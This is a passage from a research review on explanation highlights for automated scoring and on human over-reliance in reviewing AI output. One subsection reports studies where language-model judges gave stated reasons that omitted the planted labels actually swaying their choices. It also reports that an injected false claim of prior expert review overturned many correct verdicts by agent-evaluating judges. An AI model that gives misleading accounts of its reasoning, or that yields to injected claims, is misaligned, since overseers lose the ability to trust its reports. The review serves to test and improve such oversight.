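The transfer results for the language-model scorers are mixed. Deleting the sentences that SHAP selected for the three encoders changed Qwen3 235B's score by well over a point, far more than deleting the sentences Qwen3 chose itself. With Llama 3.1 8B, the effects ranged from a rise of 0.567 to a fall of 0.133. Bueno and colleagues note that the first deletion often caused a large jump, after which the score settled, and they conclude that SHAP finds sentences that matter to both kinds of scorer. But a single sentence from 15 minutes of teaching seems unlikely to account for a full point. Supporting their conclusion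 would require a further test that rules out other differences between the original and shortened transcripts.

Changes in opposite directions also cancel out in the averages. If one deletion lowers a lesson's score by half a point and another raises a different lesson's score by half a point, the mean change is 0, although both sentences mattered. A method that picks out both good and bad feedback could therefore be underrated. The average size of the changes, ignoring their direction, would be more informative.

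A bigger problem is that the scorers had learned very little. Giving every segment the same middling score would produce an average error of 0.96 points. The fine-tuned encoders had average errors of 0.96 to 1.00 points, and the language models 1.02 to 1.98. SHAP can still accurately show what a poor scorer relies on, and showing people this might be the quickest way to stop them using the scorer. But the sentences that changed BERT large's scores reveal hardly anything about good feedback, and a scorer that could tell good lessons from bad ones might depend on evidence that is harder to isolate.

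Bueno and colleagues acknowledge that deletions break up the conversation, which may affect language models more. Their experiment supports running deletion tests on the actual scorer before displaying highlights. It doesn't establish that SHAP would perform best for a current language model that scores well.

### Planting a known cause

Deletion tests start with a highlight and measure its effect. Researchers can also work in the other direction, by adding something that should not affect the score and then looking for it in the evidence:

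1. Score a text, add the cue and score it again.
2. Find the cases where the score changed.
3. Check whether the evidence for the new score includes the cue.

For the osmosis question, a developer could take answers that state no consequence and add a sentence like S4 to each. As a control, they could add a plain sentence of the same length to other copies, to check whether the scorer simply rewards longer answers. If only the technical terms raise the score, a faithful highlight should include them. A scorer that awards the extra point but quotes S2 fails the test, even if S2 looks like sensible evidence.

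In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) applied this idea to language models that choose the better of two responses and give a reason. They used 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of short stories. After each pair, they added invented labels for who wrote each response or when, then swapped the labels.

When the label dated the first factual answer to 2025 and the second to 1950, GPT-4o chose the first in 72% of pairs. With the dates swapped, it chose the first in 42%, so the date must have changed its choice in at least 30 of the 100 pairs. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rate shifted by 16 percentage points. The labels never appeared in either model's stated reasons, which usually referred to qualities such as clarity or completeness.

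*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with six models, found exceptions. Qwen3 235B mentioned the dates in 57% of its reasons for the factual answers, and Gemma 3 27B in 46%. On the stories, these figures fell to 5% and 0%, although the dates still shifted both models' choices by about 30 points. Claude 3 Haiku's choices shifted by 71 points on the stories, and it never mentioned the dates.

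A model can also mention a cue that has little overall effect on its choices. Qwen3 235B mentioned labels giving the writer's ethnicity in 46% of its reasons for the factual answers, but swapping the labels shifted its choices by only 3 points. Some individual choices may have changed in opposite directions and cancelled out. Even so, whether a model's reasons mention a cue is poor evidence of whether the cue mattered.

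These labels were outside the responses, so a display that colours only the assessed text could not have marked them. Nor could it mark a student's name or a previous examiner's score in the prompt. Developers therefore need to plant test cues in the text around the answer as well as in the answer itself.

Most of these models are now old, but newer ones with better access to evidence have a similar weakness. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) tested four language-model judges that decide whether an AI agent has completed a task. The judges could run code, query databases and inspect files. The researchers added one false sentence claiming that a domain expert had already checked the work and reached the opposite verdict.

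They ran each judge three times with the sentence and three times without it, and compared the majority verdicts. Across the judges and five collections of tasks, the false claim overturned up to 40% of correct verdicts. In one example, an agent had to move 200 rows of data into a new database. The judge confirmed that all 200 had arrived, but still failed the agent because of the supposed expert's claim.

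Brown and colleagues used a panel of three language models, one of which was also among the judges tested, to classify what had gone wrong:

- In *over-trust*, the judge investigates, reaches the right conclusion and then reverses it to agree with the claim.
- In *hallucination*, it invents evidence or a requirement to support the claim.
- In *under-investigation*, it stops at the first sign that the claim is right.

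Over-trust accounted for 67% and 75% of the wrongly overturned verdicts from the two Claude models. The other two judges had a more even mix of errors. Over-trust is probably the easiest error for a reviewer to catch, because the cited evidence contradicts the verdict. To catch invented evidence, the reviewer would have to check it against the files.

Asking for evidence did little to prevent the problem. Brown and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.6 to work out the task's requirements itself, cite something it had observed for each one, and pass the agent only if every requirement had support. The share of correct verdicts overturned fell only from 18% to 16%. This may be partly because the rule required evidence for a pass but not for a fail, and false claims of failure did more damage than false claims of success on four of the five collections.

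A one-line warning not to defer to earlier reviews worked better, reducing the figure to 5%. But the warning also reduced the share of wrong verdicts that the false sentence corrected, from 30% to 12%. Asserting that the agent had made a certain kind of error influenced Sonnet 4.6 far more than asking the model to check for one. A system that passes on an earlier reviewer's doubts would therefore do better to phrase them as questions.

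Unlike deletion tests, planted cues give researchers a known cause, but they reveal only the shortcuts someone thought to plant.

### Looking for patterns across many answers

In *記述式答案採点モデルの採点基準に対する整合性の検証*, Asazuma, Funayama and colleagues (2023) examined attributions for a large set of answers together to find shortcuts that nobody suspected. They adapted SpRAy, a method whose inventors had found that an image classifier recognised horses partly by a watermark on the photographs.

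Their question asks about Western attitudes to other people and has four criteria, including 2 points for placing the attitude in the West (criterion A) and 5 for saying that nobody thinks the same way as oneself (criterion B). The procedure has four steps:

1. Use integrated gradients to calculate an attribution for every part of every training answer, leaving out answers with very low predicted scores.
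2. Measure how similar the attributions are for each pair of answers.
3. Group similar answers with a clustering algorithm.
4. Read a few answers from each group and compare the influential phrases with the rubric.

A person can then check a handful of groups instead of hundreds of highlights. For a scorer that predicted the total score, four of the five groups centred on phrases that earn credit under the rubric. The fifth contained dissimilar answers, which the researchers had to check individually, and they found no fault in it.

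The results for criterion B were more suspicious. In several groups, "Western culture" had a strongly negative attribution, although those words belong to criterion A and should not affect B. The scorer's agreement with human markers was high (QWK 0.915), so that measure did not reveal a problem. A reviewer looking at only one answer might also have dismissed the negative value as a one-off.

Asazuma and colleagues judged the groups by reading them and did not measure how often the method finds real faults or misses them. An attribution also does not prove that the words lowered students' scores. To confirm that, someone would have to add "Western culture" to answers that lack it, remove it from answers that contain it, and see whether the points for criterion B change. If they do, students are losing points on criterion B for words that earn them points on another criterion.

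## Whether highlights help reviewers catch wrong scores

Deletions and planted cues can show that a passage changed a score, but not what a reviewer will do after reading it. A reviewer might see the problem in S4 and lower the osmosis answer from 4 to 3, or find the technical terms reassuring and confirm the 4. Experiments with people are needed to find out which happens more often, and most so far have measured something slightly different.

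### Catching errors and being right overall

Suppose a scorer marks 1,000 answers and gets 900 right. Reviewers check every score, and a school wants to know whether a new highlight helps them. In this invented case, the highlight makes reviewers better at confirming right scores but worse at correcting wrong ones:

| Reviewers | Right scores kept (of 900) | Wrong scores corrected (of 100) | Final scores that are right |
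|---|---|---|---|
| Without the highlight | 810 (90%) | 60 (60%) | 870 (87.0%) |
| With the highlight | 855 (95%) | 40 (40%) | 895 (89.5%) |
| Accepting every score | 900 (100%) | 0 | 900 (90.0%) |

The highlight raises reviewers' accuracy by 5 percentage points on correct scores and lowers it by 20 on wrong ones. Correct scores are nine times as common, so overall accuracy rises by 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 20 = 2.5 points. Someone who looked only at overall accuracy would recommend the highlight, even though reviewers catch 40 errors with it and 60 without it. Reviewers who accepted every score would have even higher overall accuracy but catch no errors.

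*Over-reliance* means accepting the scorer's output when it is wrong, and *under-reliance* means rejecting it when it is right. Here the highlight raises over-reliance from 40% to 60% of wrong scores and lowers under-reliance from 10% to 5% of right ones. A trial has to report both figures, because a change in either may not show in the total number of errors.

Fok and Weld argue that reliance should be judged by whether people rely on whichever party is likely to be more accurate, not by how each case turns out. If an AI is right 99.999% of the time and a person 60%, they consider it appropriate for the person to accept the AI's answer, even when it is wrong. In the invented case, the scorer is right 90% of the time and the reviewer 87%, so the best simple policy would be to accept every score.

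That policy makes sense for someone who only wants the most accurate set of scores, but less sense for a school that employs reviewers to find errors, or for the 100 students with wrong scores. Fok and Weld's definition also allows a more selective policy. A reviewer who has learned that the scorer over-rewards technical vocabulary could accept most scores and closely check answers like the one with S4.

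Reviewers can also notice an error without correcting it. A reviewer who changes the osmosis answer's score from 4 to 2 has noticed that something was wrong, but the student still gets the wrong score.

### Trials with graders

Zeng and colleagues followed their comparison of BERT and human graders with a small randomised experiment. They invited back ten of the 20 graders and split them into two groups of five. Each grader scored 24 answers from a new set of 36. One group saw plain answers, while the other saw answers with highlights on the words that received the most attention from BERT. The researchers told the highlight group that some of the highlighted words might help and others might not.

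Graders with highlights agreed slightly more closely with the original human scores (QWK of 0.74 against 0.71) but took longer per answer (55 seconds against 42). The time difference was statistically significant, but Zeng and colleagues report no significance test for QWK. With five graders in each group, one unusually careful grader could account for the 0.03 gap. On a scale from 1 to 5, the graders rated the highlighted words 3.0 for importance and 3.8 for usefulness in marking.

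Zeng and colleagues suggest that graders read more closely because they weren't sure the highlighted words mattered. If so, random highlights with the same warning might have worked just as well, but the experiment didn't test this.

The graders never saw BERT's scores, so the study couldn't test whether highlights helped them catch wrong ones. BERT had scored 25 of the 36 answers correctly. Separate results for the other 11 would have shown whether its highlights misled graders when its score was wrong, but each group graded those answers only about 37 times. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in caught errors from 60% to 70%, a trial needs about 350 reviews of wrong scores in each group, even if every review is independent.

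*Can AI assistance aid in the grading of handwritten answer sheets?* (Sil, Chaudhuri and Raman, 2024) reports a larger trial of keyword highlighting, in five real university exams with 17 graders and 468 submissions. The instructor typed in keywords for each question, and software highlighted exact matches in the scanned handwriting. Graders spent 31% less time on each response, but the researchers didn't measure whether their marks were right.

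Even the time saving is somewhat uncertain. Sil and colleagues compared grading times for unhighlighted answers and answers in which the software had found at least one keyword. They left out answers in which it had looked for keywords and found none, some of which may have had handwriting that people also found hard to read. In the exam they describe in detail, highlighting saved no time on three of the ten questions. One of these asked for pseudocode, and graders had to follow the student's whole explanation.

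Sil and colleagues think graders saved time because they could read a few relevant sentences instead of the full answer. This is worrying if graders also need to catch errors. An instructor might list "membrane", "root" and "turgor" as keywords for the osmosis question. S4 contains two of them, and a grader skimming the coloured words could give it the consequence point, as the invented scorer does.

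The trial closest to real score review took place in an introductory economics course at the University of Michigan. Lu, Ju and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions*, gave 11 teaching assistants a system called FeedbackWriter. For each rubric item, GPT-4o highlighted the relevant sentences in the student's essay, judged whether the essay satisfied the item, and drafted a comment. The teaching assistants could move the highlight, reverse the judgment, and use or ignore the comment. Each had these suggestions for only one of the two assignments.

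The assistants' final judgments matched the AI's in 88.7% of cases, so they reversed about 11.3%. In a separate check, an expert spent more than 13 hours going through 60 essays item by item and disagreed with the same AI procedure on 15.4% of 2,100 judgments. If the expert was right and those essays were typical, the assistants missed at least a quarter of the AI's errors, even if every reversal was a correction. This is a rough estimate from two different sets of essays, but it suggests that reviewers still miss many errors when they have a convenient display of sentences and judgments.

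The study doesn't show whether the highlights themselves helped, because the assistants saw them together with the judgments and comments. The suggestions didn't save time. The assistants scored more consistently with the suggestions, but this doesn't show that their scores were more accurate, because people who accept the same wrong suggestion also agree with each other.

Lu and colleagues mainly studied feedback. Students revised their essays more successfully after AI-assisted comments than after comments written without AI, by about 5 percentage points. GPT-4o measured this gain using the same procedure that had produced the suggestions, and there was no difference in what students had learned on an optional test afterwards.

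### Ten versions of a fact-checking assistant

The most informative experiments on what to show reviewers come from fact-checking. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) had people judge whether sentences written by Gemini, Google's language model, were accurate. Trained fact-checkers had labelled all 1,918 sentences in the full collection, and the majority of three labels counted as the right answer for each sentence.

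An AI assistant built on Gemini 1.5 Pro checked the same sentences. It broke each sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotes, explained what they implied and gave a rating. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence and used the most common rating. The assistant's confidence was the share of valid runs that gave that rating.

The assistant was right on 87.7% of the full collection, and an unaided person on 75.1%. The main comparison used the 280 sentences on which the assistant was least confident, where it was right only 60.5% of the time. Ten separate groups, averaging 72 online workers each, rated these sentences. One group worked unaided, and the others saw different combinations of these parts:

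- *Search results*: the assistant's queries, with links and short extracts from web pages.
- *Evidence*: the quotes it had selected, copied word for word, always shown together with the search results.
- *Reasoning*: the claims in the sentence, with an explanation of how the evidence bore on each.
- *Judgments*: its rating of the sentence, and of each claim if the display listed the claims.
- *Confidence*: low, medium or high, with a percentage.

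A debate group saw two complete outputs without confidence, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it wasn't.

The table shows how often individual raters were right. "No clear change" means that the difference from the unaided group was not statistically significant.

| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | Assistant right | Assistant wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the assistant | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
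| Search results | 68.7% (no clear change) | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and evidence | 73.3% (higher) | 79.3% (higher) | 64.0% (no clear change) |
| Evidence and reasoning, no judgments | No clear change | Higher | No clear change |
| Overall judgment only | No clear change | Higher | No clear change |
| Overall judgment and confidence | No clear change | Higher | Lower |
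| Evidence, reasoning and judgments | 69.8% (no clear change) | 86% (higher) | About 45% (lower) |
| Evidence, reasoning, judgments and confidence | No clear change | 84% (higher) | Lower |
| Debate | 64.9% (no clear change) | No clear change | No clear change |

The 45% follows from the other two figures in its row: (69.8 − 0.605 × 86) ÷ 0.395 ≈ 45.

Raters who saw evidence, reasoning and judgments were 2.5 points more accurate overall than unaided raters, the same difference as in the invented case with 1,000 scores. This overall difference wasn't statistically significant. But these raters did much better than unaided raters when the assistant was right and much worse when it was wrong, and both of those differences were significant. The assistant got about 111 of the 280 sentences wrong. An unaided rater would typically get 68 of those right, and a rater with the full explanation only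 50.

Only the version that showed evidence without reasoning or judgments clearly improved overall accuracy. It helped when the assistant was right and did no measurable harm when the assistant was wrong. The nearest equivalent for a score reviewer would be a display that marks the sentences relevant to each criterion but leaves out the points the scorer awarded.

Raters who saw the assistant's confidence figures still followed its wrong judgments, even though its confidence was low on all 280 sentences. Jain and colleagues had also warned raters, in the training and next to the output, that the assistant could mislead them.

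Raters who saw a debate did not over-rely on it, but apparently because they paid little attention to it. The debate version had twice as much text as the next-longest version, and nobody had trained the assistant to argue for both sides. A better debate system might help raters more.

Every version made raters slower. Raters who saw only search results took the most time and didn't clearly benefit, so extra time alone probably doesn't explain why evidence helped.

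The benefit of evidence did not last into a later round, when many raters had practised the task. Unaided accuracy on the 280 sentences had risen from 67.3% to 74.1%. Showing evidence made no significant difference, and showing the complete output with confidence lowered accuracy to 70.0%. Experienced exam markers may be more like these practised raters than like the beginners.

### Marking suspected faults

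A score highlight usually marks support for a score, but it can also mark a suspected error, which gives the reader a reason to doubt the output. In *QE4PE*, Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) tested highlights of suspected errors with professional translators correcting machine translations from English into Italian or Dutch.

Twenty-four translators edited the same 64 documents, a mixture of social media posts and biomedical abstracts. Six worked without highlights, and three other groups of six saw highlights from different sources. The researchers had planted 13 serious errors, such as swapped numbers, missing negations and wrong acronyms, and counted how many the translators fixed:

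| Source of the highlights | Planted errors highlighted | Planted errors fixed |
|---|---|---|
| No highlights | None | 44% |
| Places that earlier translators had edited | 65% | 63% |
| A model trained to find translation errors | 62% | 60% |
| The translation model's own uncertainty | 100% | 60% |

This is the most direct evidence that highlights can help people catch errors. Each group had six translators and 13 errors to find, which gave it 78 chances to fix an error. The groups with highlights fixed 12 to 15 more than the group without. But the groups were small, and some of the difference may come from the translators themselves.

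Marking every planted error didn't lead to more corrections than marking about two thirds of them. The uncertainty highlights marked a lot of acceptable text, and translators changed only 20 to 25% of the text these highlights covered. Translators may have learned to ignore them. Some said that after noticing unmarked errors, they ignored the highlights and checked every sentence.

Reviewers may overlook problems that aren't highlighted. In one case, the machine translation contained an addition that wasn't in the original. All six translators without highlights fixed it. The trained model's highlights didn't mark it in either language, and only three of the six translators who saw those highlights fixed it. This is weak evidence, since it comes from a single error with six people per group, but a reviewer who saw highlights on S1 and S3 could overlook S4 in the same way.

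Most translators said the highlights hadn't helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed, but the counts of errors caught suggest that the highlights did help. The graders in the study by Zeng and colleagues also rated how useful their highlights were, but such ratings can't replace a count of errors caught.

Italian translators edited more with highlights, while Dutch translators edited less. The Italian translators changed 12 to 16% of the text with highlights and 5% without them. The Dutch translators changed 9 to 11% with highlights and 14% without them. Sarti and colleagues think cultural differences may contribute, but only three translators per language worked without highlights, so individual habits could matter too.

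Written critiques can explain what a fault is, which highlights can't. A critique of the osmosis answer could state that S4 lists terms without giving a consequence. The reviewer would then have to check the critique as well as the score. The best-known example of a system that writes critiques is CriticGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained to find bugs. According to Jain and colleagues, CriticGPT did better than individual people, but people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone. They also mention that finding more faults comes with inventing more.

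### Whether an explanation makes checking easier

Fok and Weld propose that explanations help only as far as they let people check the AI's answer, which would account for many of these results. They reviewed 29 results from published studies to see when people with AI advice did better than both people alone and the AI alone. People given explanations did so in all five tasks where Fok and Weld judged that the explanation allowed checking. They did so in only three of the other 24, and in those three, showing the AI's answer and confidence without an explanation had the same effect.

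Five of the 29 results involved highlights on text, for tasks such as spotting fake reviews or toxic comments. None of the five showed a benefit clearly caused by the highlights themselves.

They illustrate the difference with two highlights. A highlighted sentence from a trusted source that names Ulm as Albert Einstein's birthplace is enough to confirm where he was born. But highlighted praise from early in a film review doesn't show that the review is positive, because the reviewer may go on to call the film terrible. The AI's conclusion can therefore be wrong even when the highlighted words are real and relevant.

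A reviewer can settle some scoring questions from a highlight alone, such as whether S3 earns the example point. Checking a holistic score requires reading the whole essay, because the rest may be weak even if the highlighted paragraph is good.

Another of Fok and Weld's examples is even closer to holistic scoring. Suppose a maze has three exits and the AI claims that one is the nearest. Drawing the route to that exit doesn't help much, because a person would still have to find the other two routes. Fok and Weld predict that drawing all three would help. Similarly, a reviewer who sees evidence that an essay deserves a 4 can't rule out a 3 or a 5 without also seeing how well the essay fits those levels.

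A poor highlight also saves no time when the score is correct. If a scorer correctly awarded 2 points for the process but highlighted S4, a careful reviewer would still have to search the answer for S1.

The theory has two weaknesses. First, Fok and Weld decided for themselves which explanations allowed checking, and the results they were explaining were already known, so the pattern in their table is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be. Second, their standard is whether reviewers do better than the AI alone, which is different from whether they catch errors. In the invented case, unaided reviewers correct 60 wrong scores but fail this standard, because they also overturn 90 right ones and end up below the scorer's 90% accuracy.

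The DeepMind experiments came later and provide a fairer test. For a claim that strawberries are a significant source of vitamin C, the assistant's evidence included two numbers that anyone can compare, an adult's daily requirement of 40 mg and a figure of 58.8 mg per 100 g of strawberries. The search results contained much of the same information, but raters had to find it themselves. Selected evidence helped, while search results alone did not, as the theory predicts.

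The theory doesn't explain why the benefit disappeared when raters also saw the assistant's reasoning and judgments. Those raters had the same quotes and could have checked them just as easily, but seeing a conclusion probably made checking seem less necessary. Making checks easier is therefore not enough if the display also gives people a reason to skip them.

The translation results fit reasonably well. A translator can compare a highlighted phrase with the English original in a few seconds, instead of searching at length for errors. But even when highlights marked every planted error, translators left 40% of them in place.

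Zeng and colleagues highlight words with high attention weights. These words don't show that an answer meets the rubric, so the theory would predict little benefit from highlighting them. The small improvement in QWK is too uncertain to be evidence against the theory.

### Remedies for over-reliance

The most obvious remedy is to ask reviewers to score an answer before they see the automated score. This addresses the risk that Fok and Weld describe as anchoring, where people who see a recommendation first adjust their own judgment towards it. Jain and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which making people commit to an initial decision reduced over-reliance. However, this approach takes people more effort and time.

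For the osmosis answer, the reviewer would read all four sentences, give 3 points and then learn that the scorer had given 4. The disagreement would show that the answer needs a second look, and a highlight on S4 would show where to look. In the invented case with 1,000 scores, unaided reviewers disagree with the scorer on 90 right scores and at least 60 wrong ones, so a second look could concentrate on about 150 answers. It would miss errors that the reviewer and scorer both make, such as giving too much credit for technical vocabulary.

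Graders may welcome judging the work themselves before they see the AI's judgment. Before building FeedbackWriter, Lu and colleagues followed five teaching assistants through a semester, and four of them wanted to work in this order. The finished system left the comment boxes and scores empty so that assistants had to fill them in deliberately, but it showed the AI's judgment on each rubric item from the start. Hiding those judgments until the assistant had made one would have been a small change to the display, but assistants would then have had to find the relevant sentences themselves unless the highlights stayed visible.

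One compromise is to keep the highlights and hide only the score, similar to DeepMind's evidence-only version. This saves reviewers some searching without suggesting a score. The choice of passages can still influence them, since marking S4 under "consequence" implies that the answer includes a consequence. A more neutral display would mark every sentence that might be relevant, including S2.

Fok and Weld also discuss showing evidence for and against several possible answers instead of recommending one. For the osmosis answer, a display could give the case for 3 points next to the case for 4. Results for such methods are mixed. Jain and colleagues report that in earlier studies, arguments for both sides reduced over-reliance but made people reject more correct answers. Their own debate version didn't significantly change accuracy.

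Paying people for accuracy could also encourage them to check answers, which takes more effort than accepting them, but it didn't eliminate over-reliance in a study by Jain and colleagues. They offered raters a bonus equal to an hour's pay if at least 80% of their ratings were right. On sentences the assistant had got wrong, the bonus raised unaided raters' accuracy from 61.4% to 67.1%. Raters who were offered the same bonus but saw the assistant's reasoning and judgments were still significantly less accurate on those sentences than the unaided raters.

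Developers can also choose which cases people review. Jain and colleagues accepted the assistant's rating when its confidence was above 62% and otherwise used the majority vote of several people. Overall accuracy rose from 87.7% for the assistant alone to 89.3% with unaided people and 91.3% with people who saw evidence. The group that saw evidence worked later and included people with more practice, which may explain some of its advantage. With practised raters from the same later round, overall accuracy was 90.3% without evidence and 90.5% with it.

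This method sends people to the cases where they are most likely to help, but it limits how many errors they can catch. The assistant made about 236 errors on the 1,918 sentences, and only about 111 of them were on the 280 sentences that people checked. Even perfect reviewers would therefore have missed about 125 errors, more than half of the total. A school that sends only uncertain scores to reviewers would have the same problem whenever its scorer gives a wrong score with high confidence, as it might for an answer full of technical terms. To find those errors, reviewers would also need to check a random sample of the high-confidence scores.

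## What readers wrongly infer from a highlight

In the translation trial, some translators missed an error that the highlights had not marked, perhaps because they assumed unmarked text was correct. Readers often have to work out for themselves what the colour in a display means, and the osmosis answer shows five ways they can misread it.

| What the reader infers | Highlight shown | What the scorer actually did |
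|---|---|---|
| The marked passage caused the score | S2, for the consequence | It gave that point for S4 |
| Unmarked text did not matter | S1 and S3 | It also gave a point for S4 |
| Changing the passage would change the score | S1 | It still gives 4 without S1, because S2 is enough |
| The scorer read the passage as a person would | S4, for the consequence | It rewarded technical vocabulary |
| A genuine quotation makes the score right | S4, quoted exactly | It gave 4 when the right score was 3 |

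A reader can make one of these mistakes without making the others. S1 and S2 together account for 2 of the 4 points, so a reader can reasonably think that S1 contributed to the score, but would be wrong to expect the score to fall without it. A student who expects this might spend a long time polishing S1 without raising the score.

Deleting a passage doesn't show whether the score depends on what the passage means. The score falls to 3 without S4, just as it would if the scorer had given the point for a consequence. Testing this requires changing the meaning of S4 instead. If the student replaces it with "The root cells swell and become firm," the answer now includes a real consequence and should score 4. But the scorer's rule gives no point for the new sentence, so the score falls to 3. A teacher who believed that S4 had earned the point by stating a consequence would not expect a better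 answer to lose it.

### Why a faithful highlight can mislead

Jacovi and Goldberg trace such mistakes to the way people explain each other's behaviour. We look for both the cause of an action and the intention behind it, even when the action is by an object that has no intentions. In a 1944 experiment by Heider and Simmel, participants attributed emotions and aims to animated shapes. Similarly, someone who sees a highlighted passage tends to assume that it was deliberately chosen as a reason for the score.

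Jacovi and Goldberg list six claims that readers might reasonably infer from a highlight. For example, readers may think that the marked text was enough for the decision, or that it includes everything that informed the decision. Some of the claims conflict, since one is that the text was selected before the decision and another is that it was selected after. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that a select-then-predict system can't guarantee any of the six, particularly if both of its parts learned the task during training. Yet researchers usually accept its highlights as faithful.

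One of their invented examples is a film review: "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." The selector has learned to associate "Iran" with negative reviews, so it classifies this one as negative. But it has also learned to mark the words that people would mark, so it passes only "disappointed" to the predictor. The highlight is faithful in the usual sense, because the predictor received nothing else. A reader would conclude that the system had made the innocent mistake of giving a mild complaint too much weight, and would not suspect that the name of a country had determined the result. In a job interview, the same process could hide the influence of a candidate's nationality.

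In another example, the highlight for a long, mixed review of a book holder is the single word "nice". A customer can't tell from this whether the holder's sturdiness affected the score, because the selector may have used the whole review to choose which word to pass on.

Jacovi and Goldberg therefore consider it an ethical issue when developers try to make highlights more convincing. Readers want to understand the decision, but a convincing highlight may only persuade them to accept it.

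The argument rests on general findings in psychology and on invented cases. Jacovi and Goldberg's experiments tested models rather than readers, so they don't show how often people make each of the six assumptions. An experienced examiner might make fewer of them than a student.

### How people read coloured words

Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, tested how people interpret highlights when the meaning of the colour is clear. They showed 50 online workers 150 sentences from English reviews, with words in different shades of red. A darker shade meant the word had more influence on a model that judged whether the review was positive or negative. For one word in each sentence, participants answered the question "How important (1-7) do you think the word […] was to the model?"

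The shades were random, so long words were no more likely to be dark than short ones. If people rated long words as more important than short words of the same shade, the difference had to come from the readers.

The shade had by far the largest effect on the ratings, so participants did use the colours, but other features also mattered. Ratings rose with word length up to about eight characters and then fell. They were lower in longer sentences, and higher for strongly positive or negative words than for neutral ones. They also depended on how dark the word was compared with the rest of the sentence, and rose as participants worked through the 150 sentences.

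The researchers repeated the experiment in German and with real attributions. A follow-up by Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023), in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, used 150 sentences from Wikipedia and a model that was supposed to tell facts from non-facts. In every experiment, word length had a significant effect:

| Experiment | Participants | Source of the shades | Other features with a significant effect |
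|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, English reviews | 50 | Random | Sentence length, order of presentation, sentiment, rank of the shade |
| 2022, German fact-checking | 25 | Random | Sentence length, order, position in the sentence, capital letters, grammatical role |
| 2022, English reviews | 60 | Integrated gradients | Word frequency, rank of the shade |
| 2023, English fact-checking | 64 | Random | Order, capital letters, grammatical role, neighbouring words |
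| 2023, English fact-checking | 36 | SHAP | Order, capital letters, grammatical role, neighbouring words |

The effect of sentiment is the most worrying for scoring. Schuff and colleagues think participants found it hard to judge what mattered to the model, so they partly judged what would matter to themselves instead. Some comments support this. One participant couldn't see why a full stop would be important and rated it 3, "even though the AI coded it as red color". A teacher might likewise play down a highlight on S4 because a list of terms seems an unlikely reason for a point, and so miss that the model wrongly gave credit for the list.

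Other comments come closer to assuming that unmarked text did not matter. Participants seemed to treat very pale words as different in kind from words that looked uncoloured, although the underlying numbers differed only slightly. One participant gave a surname the lowest rating and wrote that the model "probably didn't even notice the last name".

The 2023 experiments showed that a word's apparent importance also depends on the words next to it. With random shades, a dark "New" made "York" seem more important, because the two words form a phrase. A dark neighbour outside the phrase made the word seem less important. When the shades showed SHAP values, the word to the right within a phrase had an effect instead, and the direction of that effect depended on the shade of the word that participants were rating. Designers therefore can't correct for neighbouring words with a single rule.

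Jacovi and colleagues question whether displays should keep colouring individual words. In the osmosis answer, a display could give "turgor pressure" one shade instead of two, or colour the whole of S4. But larger units may also mislead readers. These experiments tested only words, but if length affects sentences in the same way, S1, with 18 words, would look more important than S4, with 10, when both have the same shade.

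The ratings also can't be checked for accuracy, because there is no correct rating for a particular shade of red. They show that irrelevant features influence readers, but not that this leads to wrong decisions. The participants were online workers rating short texts. Examiners checking scores against a rubric have a different task, and might pay more attention to a passage's meaning than to its shade.

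### Displays that might prevent the mistakes

Changing how a highlight looks can remove some distortions. In their third experiment, Schuff and colleagues compared ordinary colouring with two alternatives. The first used bar charts to show each word's importance separately from the text, which removed the effect of word length. The second adjusted the shades to compensate for errors predicted from the first experiment. This removed the effect of presentation order, but word length still distorted the ratings in a different way. Most of the other effects remained with both alternatives.

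Readers can't tell from a bar chart how the system chose the passages. The table compares displays that give readers more information and shows what researchers have tested on people.

| Display | Mistake it addresses | Tests with people |
|---|---|---|
| A label explaining how the system chose the passage | The passage caused the score | General warnings, but no comparison with and without them |
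| The score after removing the passage | Changing the passage would change the score | None in the work on contrastive highlights described below |
| Evidence against the score beside evidence for it | A genuine quotation makes the score right | A debate display in fact-checking, with no clear change in accuracy |
| A line for each point that has no passage | Unmarked text did not matter | None in the studies of omissions, which tested software |

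A useful label has to describe the method that the product uses. For example:

- For a deletion test: "The score falls by 1 point without this sentence."
- For a scorer trained on human markings: "This resembles passages that teachers marked in earlier answers."
- For a quotation from a language model: "The scoring model supplied this quotation. Software has checked only that the words are in the answer."
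- For a highlight from a second model: "A separate program chose this passage and did not set the score."

Existing evidence suggests that labels may not be enough. In the DeepMind fact-checking experiments, raters saw warnings that the assistant could mislead them and still followed its wrong judgments. But every rater who used the assistant saw these warnings, so the experiments can't show how many mistakes the warnings prevented. A specific statement about one passage might also work better than a general warning.

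The display can show readers the score after a deletion instead of asking them to be careful. For S1, it would show "4 without this sentence", which corrects the idea that S1 was necessary. But readers could then think that the explanation of osmosis earned nothing, so the display should also show that deleting both S1 and S2 lowers the score to 2.

Jacovi and Goldberg propose a way for readers to test their own view of the answer. The reader chooses an alternative result and marks the text that supports it. If the model gives the alternative result for that text alone, the system looks for the smallest addition that restores the original result. Suppose the scorer gives the osmosis answer 4 points, but a reviewer thinks it deserves 3 and marks S1 and S3. The scorer gives these two sentences alone 3 points. Adding S2 leaves the score at 3, but adding S4 brings it back to 4, so the system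 highlights S4 as the difference.

This works well because the reviewer supplied the right grounds for a 3. Jacovi and Goldberg also describe an automatic version, which can start from the longest selection that gives the alternative result. Here two selections tie for longest, one with S1, S2 and S3 and the other with S1, S2 and S4. The second, which leaves out S3, would lead the system to highlight S3, even though that sentence deserved its point. A reviewer's judgment can therefore make the highlight more useful.

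The paper illustrates the method with news articles that a model had misclassified. One was a business story about Siemens that the model had labelled as science and technology. Given only the body of the article, the model labelled it as business. Adding "Siemens", "Cell" or "Users" from the headline was enough to change the label. A developer could learn from this that the headline caused the error, but the paper didn't test whether readers understand such displays correctly.

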